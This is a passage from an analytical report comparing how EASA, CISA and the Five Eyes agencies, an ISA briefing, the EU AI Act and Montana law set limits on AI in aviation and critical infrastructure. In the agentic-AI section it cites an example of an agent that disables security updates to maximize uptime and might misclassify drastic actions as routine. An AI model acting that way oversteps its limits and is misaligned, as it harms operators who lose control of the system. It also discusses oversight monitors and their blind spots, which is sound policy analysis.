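The second limit matters for predictive maintenance, where developers often use unsupervised anomaly detection because they have too few failures to label. Some of the parts with the fewest recorded failures are those that engineers have made most reliable because a failure would be catastrophic. If EASA applied the same limit to maintenance software, it would rule out anomaly detection for some parts where developers have no good alternative. That exclusion seems justified, since GE Aviation's anomaly detector found no sign of G-REDL's failing gear.

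Aircraft designers can sometimes assign a lower grade to each of two parts that back each other up. Issue 02 doesn't allow this within the AI part of a system. It also warns developers who duplicate a function to check that the two versions don't make the same errors.

### What Issue 03 would add

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers level 3, where the user may be elsewhere or absent altogether.

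*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposal's opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system sends an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors in place of a human.

Remote oversight depends on the AI or a monitor detecting the problem, and on the person having time to respond. Delegated oversight removes the need for a person to respond in time, but makes detection more important. It resembles runtime assurance, though imitating a watchful person could be much harder than comparing a tank's level with a threshold. If the overseer were a learned model trained on the same data as the controller, both could miss the same fault.

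The essay also reports a proposal called net safety benefit. Certification has traditionally been based on the consequences of a system's failure, with no credit for accidents the system prevents. Under the proposal, an AI that clearly made operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one grade lower than usual. An EASA board would decide each case. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and no system's assurance level could fall below a set minimum.

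A good argument for this is that if an AI would prevent ten accidents for every one it caused, rejecting it because its developers couldn't afford the usual assurance would lead to nine more accidents. But a lower grade also means weaker evidence that the AI would cause only one. If engineers did less testing and could no longer rule out that it would cause 12, the AI might make flying more dangerous, even though it received the lower grade for making flying safer. EASA would need the strongest evidence about the benefit itself, preferably from comparisons like the alternating days in the BCOOLER trials.

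According to the essay, the proposal also lets developers gather experience in "shadow operations". A natural way to do this is to run the AI on live data while a person or another system stays in control. This would suit an AI that predicts failures, because the developer can compare its predictions with later failures. It is less informative about an AI controller, because the controller's commands aren't carried out and so don't change the readings it receives next. A controller that overcorrects in response to delayed readings might look harmless while a good operator is in control, then make a tank overflow once it takes over.

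Issue 03 reports that developers could use off-the-shelf language models only after careful evaluation and under strict limits on how much harm a failure could do.

The table lists the levels and the evidence that changes most between them. At every level, developers also have to describe the intended use and assess safety and security. They also need evidence about the data and the model, and how detailed it must be depends on severity.

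| Level | Infrastructure example | What the AI does | Evidence about people and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Program that fills gaps in old flow records | Processes information with no user or decision | None specific to a user |
| 1A | Pump failure forecaster | Informs a person | Displays that meet existing design guidelines |
| 1B | GridOptions | Suggests actions | Explanations that help the user judge a suggestion in time |
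| 2A | Scheduler that sends an accepted plan to the pumps | Carries out actions under full human authority | Ability to check each decision and stop each action; practice to keep up skills |
| 2B | Grid assistant that exchanges tasks with an operator (hypothetical) | Makes some decisions itself | The same, plus good communication, a shared picture of the situation and more protection against skill loss |
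| 3A | Learned controller for a building's chillers | Decides and acts; a person responds to alerts | Proposed: effective remote oversight |
| 3B | Learned controller at a station with no link to a control room | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Proposed: an independent system that takes the overseer's place |

### From concept papers to rules

EASA has started to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA hopes eventually to use the framework across aviation. The consultation was due to last three months (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to fit the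 framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals.

Manufacturers also need agreed methods for meeting the objectives. Issue 02 sets some objectives for which EASA had no accepted method, especially at the highest grades. EASA gives the lack of accepted methods as one reason for its limits on dangerous uses. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025.

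### Scales in other industries

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI defines four levels of autonomy. At the first, AI provides insight to people. At the second, it makes recommendations that people check and carry out. At the third, it operates equipment under human supervision, and at the fourth it does so unsupervised. Unlike EASA's scale, this one partly accounts for consequences, because the first level covers only uses that would not affect a plant's safety, security or control. A failure forecaster that replaced inspections of an emergency cooling pump would be hard to place at that level, even if it only displayed a number.

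Railways use grades of automation. At grade 1 a driver runs the train with automatic protection, and at grade 2 the train drives itself between stations with a driver in the cab. Grade 3 needs only an attendant on board, and grade 4 needs no staff on the train. These grades classify trains by staffing and don't describe how the software works. The driverless metros in Lille and Vancouver reached grade 4 without machine learning, while a line with human drivers may use it to find track defects. A railway would therefore need something like learning assurance in addition to its grades.

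Japan has taken a different approach for industrial plants. In 2020, three government bodies published guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety that divide quality into three layers: what the whole system achieves in use, how well the AI's output contributes to that, and how sound the AI's data and design are. This structure suits predictive maintenance because engineers can start with the accident they want to prevent and work back to the data they need. It is less useful for deciding what a human supervisor must be able to do.

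Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of human oversight for critical infrastructure, chosen partly by the consequences of each decision. A single grid controller could therefore have one mode for balancing loads and another for restoring service. EASA would instead give the whole system the highest level that applied.

Water and grid operation don't appear to have an equivalent of EASA's scale, where a regulator lists the evidence for each level. The closest thing is the distinction CISA and its partners draw between passive and active AI. A utility that wants more detail could borrow EASA's levels, but it would need its own severity grades, since aviation's depend heavily on what happens to an aircraft and the people on board.

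### Do levels measure the wrong thing?

The main objection to scales like EASA's is that they describe who decides but not how much harm a bad decision could do. A serious mistake by the gearbox model could kill 16 people, while one by the terminal's heating controller would make a building cold. Yet a regulator who considered only the level of autonomy would examine the heating controller more closely.

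For EASA, severity determines how deep the evidence must go, and the level of autonomy helps determine what kind is relevant. Suppose two AI systems protect the same pump, and a failure of either would flood the same street. If one only warns an operator, the utility needs to know whether operators notice and understand the warning. If the other stops the pump itself, the utility needs to know whether anything would correct a wrong command, so it would be essential to test an override button, which would be pointless for the system that only warns.

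This reply is convincing if severity is assessed correctly, but that is harder in infrastructure than it looks. An engineer looking at one pumping station's controller might reasonably call its failure minor, even though the same model could fail at 100 stations at once. The severity grade should therefore account for every site that uses the model.

Severity can also change after approval, without any change to the software. If a utility cancels its pump inspections, the failure forecaster's mistakes become more serious, yet the forecaster is still 1A. EASA's proposed test for AI tools would reveal the change because it depends on whether anyone independently verifies the output. The utility would have to repeat its safety assessment whenever it removed a check.

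## Where official guidance and law draw the line

Under EASA's proposed test, a utility that cancels an inspection can change how much evidence its AI tool needs. Most other official documents use different criteria, so the same system can pass one test and fail another. Security agencies consider whether a person approves the AI's actions, and a group of control-system suppliers considers what kind of AI it is. The test in EU law is whether the AI protects people or property from harm, while Montana asks operators to write a risk policy.

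### Human approval

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, citing safety and latency. Some AI systems do respond too slowly for the process they control, but a person is usually slower still, so a conventional controller would be a better remedy for latency.

The word "limit" allows exceptions. When AI does change control logic, the agencies suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a second sensor's. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, as Melbourne's pump optimiser does when its counter stops. If the AI only makes recommendations, operators can handle them through their existing procedure for approving changes.

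The agencies are stricter about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They worry that a model may produce a plausible but false answer. The rule clearly covers a model that trips a pump. It is less clear whether it covers one that summarises alarms for an operator who then decides whether to trip the pump, because a summary that leaves out the important alarm has in effect made the decision.

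AI agents have separate guidance in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) wrote together. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. They also say that a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval.

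The agent should not make that choice, because it might classify a drastic action as routine. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The leak agent described earlier could do something similar by raising an alarm's threshold. Under this guidance, the utility running it would rank each action by likely harm and by how easily staff could reverse it. The agent would then need approval to close a main valve but not to draft a work order.

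The agencies suggest that several agents agree before any of them takes an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also agree when the stakes are high. Agreement among agents offers little protection if they all run the same model, since they may make the same mistake. The agencies also recommend giving agents more independence in stages and withdrawing it after failures. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

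Both documents are guidance, and CISA and its partners describe theirs as voluntary. The guidance on agents is mainly about office computing, though its intended readers include infrastructure operators. Neither document sets a minimum for how many bad recommendations the approving person must catch, so an operator could follow the advice even if the approval is only a formality.

### Type of technology

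*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) separates generative AI from other machine learning. The briefing comes from the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for industrial control, but does not reflect ISA's official position. It grew out of research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, with a working group that included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric.

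The group wants a "bright line" beyond which generative AI may not act by itself. A human "command broker" would decide what to do, using the AI's advice and the plant's instruments. The group would let machine learning that it considers deterministic act without a person, even where a failure would be extremely serious.

| How critical the controlled system is | Generative AI | Deterministic machine learning |
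|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as safety-related nuclear equipment | Guides an operator, who decides | May act by itself |
| Middle | Informs an operator, who decides | May act by itself |
| Lowest | May take limited actions by itself | May act by itself |

The briefing places the bright line between the top and middle rows. But both rows require a human decision for generative AI, so the practical change comes between the middle and bottom rows.

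The group begins its argument in the 1990s, when nuclear engineers planned to replace analog circuits with software. The new programs were too long to verify mathematically, and some engineers put the limit at about 20,000 lines of code. For a few very high-stakes systems, engineers built a simple logic device around the complex one and tested the simple device completely. The group believes that engineers can mostly verify machine-learning algorithms too, but not generative models, whose answers vary.

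A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test. To show that a generative model gives a wrong command no more than once in 1,000 tries on one set of readings, engineers need about 3,000 error-free runs with those readings. For a deterministic model, they need only one. Investigators can also replay an accident with a deterministic program and get the same result.

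A plant rarely produces exactly the same readings twice. With as many measurements as BCOOLER used, engineers can test almost none of the possible combinations, whether or not the system is deterministic. A deterministic neural network may be wrong on some of the untested ones, and it will repeat those errors whenever the same readings recur. Developers can also remove most of a language model's randomness by making it always choose the most likely next word, but it might then recommend the same wrong switch every time.

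The briefing also describes machine-learning software that keeps adjusting as it runs. If a controller uses such software, last month's tests may not apply to this month's version, even if each version is deterministic.

Whether an AI contains a language model matters less than whether engineers can limit the harm from any output it might produce. The monitor on the water tank limited the harm even from a random number generator. The simple device from the 1990s also limits harm, and it could protect a plant from either kind of AI. Still, the bright line is a useful rule of thumb, because a buyer can usually find out whether a product contains a language model, and language models have extra weaknesses, such as following instructions hidden in text.

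In one of the briefing's fictional examples, an operator named Jim manages car chargers and other small equipment on a local grid. A support vector machine, an older machine-learning method, produces a forecast that helps set how much power a charging station may draw. Jim raises the limit on his AI assistant's advice, but the forecast is wrong and the overloaded power line disconnects. Both the bright line and a rule requiring human approval would have allowed this, because the forecasting method was not generative and a person made the decision. The briefing's remedy is to have software check the plan against live grid readings.

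### Safety function

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in aircraft and trains can also be high-risk, but through the rules for those products.

An amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component can now qualify in two ways:

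- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property
- its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property

Software used solely for aims such as convenience, efficiency or better performance does not qualify as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception matters for controllers, because a pump optimiser sold only to save electricity may still be a safety component if its failure could leave a hospital without water. The European Union changed the definition because the old one was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

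The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the rules. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the Act. The Commission published them in May 2026, before the amendment became law.

Monitoring can count as a safety function under the draft. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft lists six such functions. One is detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm. Another is detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if nobody dealt with them. The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line:

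| AI system | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the supply of drinking water |
| Detector of heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | If it fails, people may be on a bridge when it collapses |
| Detector of unusual grid data, supporting decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Warning of a coming outage, sent to a grid control centre | No | It is one precaution among several, and an operator decides what to do |
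| Predictive maintenance for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently of it |
| Forecast of grid imbalances every 15 minutes | No | The link between an error and any harm is indirect |

The third and fourth systems are hard to tell apart because both detect trouble on a grid and inform an operator. The Commission argues that a wrong warning of an outage would not cause one. That is true of false alarms, but the argument doesn't cover outages that the system fails to predict.

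Being an extra precaution can't be enough to exclude a system, because the Commission also describes the bridge detector as an extra precaution. A better explanation is that other safeguards would catch what the excluded systems miss. If so, a failure forecaster could become high-risk when a utility cancels its inspections, because nobody else would be looking for the maintenance needs it detects.

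In that case the utility, not the software's developer, would have changed how people relied on the forecasts. Under the Act, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then share its documentation and describe the system's known limitations and ways it can fail. It is exempt from this obligation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor could put this in its contract and leave the utility to produce the evidence alone.

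Another gap in the draft is that a system is high-risk under the infrastructure category only if the authorities have designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law, as McCann FitzGerald explains. If 100 small water companies used the same pump controller and none had this status, the controller would fall outside the category at all 100, even though one fault could stop all their pumps at once.

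### The EU's duties and dates

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data for training and testing, and write technical documentation. They must also design the system to keep logs, resist errors and attacks, and allow effective human oversight. The oversight rules mention automation bias. Operators must assign oversight to trained people who have the authority to intervene. For AI in the infrastructure category, providers generally assess their own compliance, so an outside body may never check the evidence.

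The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in the infrastructure category, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU said the delay was partly because technical standards were not ready.

Systems already in use before December 2027 will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, McCann FitzGerald reports, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment clarifies that if one unit is on the market or in use before the cut-off, later units of the same model are exempt too, a point that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls decisive. A supplier that installed a single pump controller in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design to private water companies after the cut-off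 without meeting the duties. The supplier would also have a reason to delay a major redesign, even one that made the controller safer.

### Duties on operators in the United States

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* was signed into law on 16 April 2025. Most of the act restricts the government, which may limit people's lawful use of computers only for compelling reasons. One section covers critical infrastructure controlled in whole or in part by a "critical artificial intelligence system". The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as NIST's.

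The act requires the policy after the operator starts using the system but sets no deadline. It doesn't require the operator to test or review the policy. A plan written to meet federal requirements also counts.

As first introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to test a fallback that kept the facility running without the AI, and review their policy every year. Legislators removed all of these requirements. The original version was a better safeguard than a written policy alone, because a tested fallback can keep water flowing when the AI fails.

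Montana's act covers many of the facilities it should. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) lists pump stations, water treatment plants, substations, railway tracks, dams and pipelines, though not data centres. The act is less clear about which AI systems it covers. A system is "critical" if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act doesn't define "consequential decision". It also exempts software that answers questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, as long as a usage policy forbids unlawful content. Such a policy wouldn't stop a model from recommending a lawful but disastrous change to the grid.

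US grid and nuclear regulators also put duties on operators, based on what the equipment does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is strictest about safety-related equipment, which must keep working during and after the accidents a plant is designed to survive. NERC's standards sort the grid's computer systems into high, medium and low impact. Because these categories depend on the equipment's role, replacing a conventional program with an AI one does not by itself move the equipment into a less demanding category.

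The nuclear industry's switch to software offers a precedent for learned controllers. By the early 2010s, plants had replaced some safety-related circuit boards with programs too long to verify mathematically. In their applications, companies discussed performance testing as a substitute for that verification, and the NRC approved the upgrades. An applicant might propose something similar for a learned controller, within the limits of what testing can show.

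Roxey and the suppliers complained in April 2025 that a lack of regulatory guidance on AI made companies hesitant to invest. They suggested restricting AI in the functions that each regulator exists to protect, such as nuclear safety, and assessing it case by case elsewhere. They also noted that US regulators' rules typically bind operators, not equipment suppliers. If 100 utilities buy the same model, each may have to investigate it separately, possibly without access to the training data. The AI Act avoids some of this duplication by putting most of its duties on the provider.

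### Four hard cases

The table shows which of the four approaches would restrict a system or impose extra duties because of its AI. It uses the Montana act for the duty on operators.

| Case | Human approval | Type of technology | EU safety function | Montana's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forecast that replaces an inspection | No | No | Probably, if nothing else would catch the fault | Probably not |
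| A deterministic learned controller for a cooling plant | Yes | No | Only if its failure would endanger people or property | Only at a listed facility, and if its decisions are "consequential" |
| A language model's switching plan, approved in five seconds | Not if it only advises | No | Probably, if the plan is meant to prevent danger | Probably not |
| A conventional relay that acts in milliseconds | Not in practice | No | No | No |

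The forecast passes most of the tests because it controls nothing and a person still plans the maintenance. The EU's definition comes closest to covering it, but only under a broad reading of draft guidelines. None of the four approaches explicitly requires a new assessment when an operator stops doing a check because it trusts an AI system. A regulator could add that requirement without deciding how much control AI should have.

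The approaches differ most clearly on the cooling controller. Security agencies would limit it because nobody approves each change, while the ISA briefing would allow it because it is deterministic. Neither answer depends on whether the plant has independent temperature limits and a conventional controller to fall back on. Those protections could matter under the EU's definition, because they affect whether a failure would endanger anyone. To apply that definition, someone would have to examine the particular plant, which takes more work than checking whether a person approves each change or whether the system uses a language model.

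The switching plan has a human command broker, so it satisfies the briefing. But if the plan has 12 steps, five seconds gives the operator less than half a second for each. CISA and its partners could object that the model is really making a safety decision, but the record would show that a human approved it. If the model is part of an agent, the Five Eyes guidance is firmer, because switching a high-voltage grid is not a low-risk task. Montana's exemption for tools that use ordinary language would probably cover the plan. If it were classed as high-risk under the AI Act, the duties on oversight and automation bias would at least apply.

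The relay operates a breaker without human approval, yet it passes all four tests. It might count as AI under the broad definition that CISA and its partners use, but their guidance focuses on machine learning and language models. The AI Act and Montana's act exclude devices that simply follow rules written by engineers. This exclusion is sensible because a relay that had to act within 50 milliseconds would be useless if it waited five seconds for approval, and engineers can test its threshold directly. Relays still need their own rules, since badly set protection helped spread the Iberian blackout.

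### What strict lines cost

Critics can argue that strict limits on AI prevent it from making infrastructure safer. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they could not operate if a person had to approve every turn. In Spain, staff had no time to connect the equipment that would have lowered the voltage. The Five Eyes agencies accept some loss of efficiency to contain risk, but a rule that delays a safer controller also leads to avoidable deaths.

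Suppose a group of plants has 10 accidents a year under human control, and engineers expect an AI controller to reduce that to 4. If they are right, every year of delay causes six avoidable accidents. But suppose there is also a chance *p* that the controller has a hidden fault and would cause 40 a year. The expected number of accidents is then

4(1 − *p*) + 40*p* = 4 + 36*p*,

which is less than 10 only if *p* is below one in six. At 5 per cent the AI is clearly better, with 5.8 expected accidents a year. At 20 per cent it is worse, with 11.2. Asking for evidence before granting control is worthwhile if it can distinguish these two situations quickly enough.

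Operators can sometimes get the safety gain without AI. In Spain, for example, a conventional device could switch the voltage equipment automatically. A utility can also let an AI controller act within hard limits and widen them as evidence accumulates, much as the Five Eyes agencies suggest for AI agents.

The objection is therefore stronger against a ban than against a duty to provide evidence. The AI Act lets a high-risk system operate if its provider and operator meet their obligations. The ISA briefing makes no such allowance for generative AI in the most critical systems, where a person would still have to make each decision no matter how well a generative controller performed or how reliable the shutdown system around it was.
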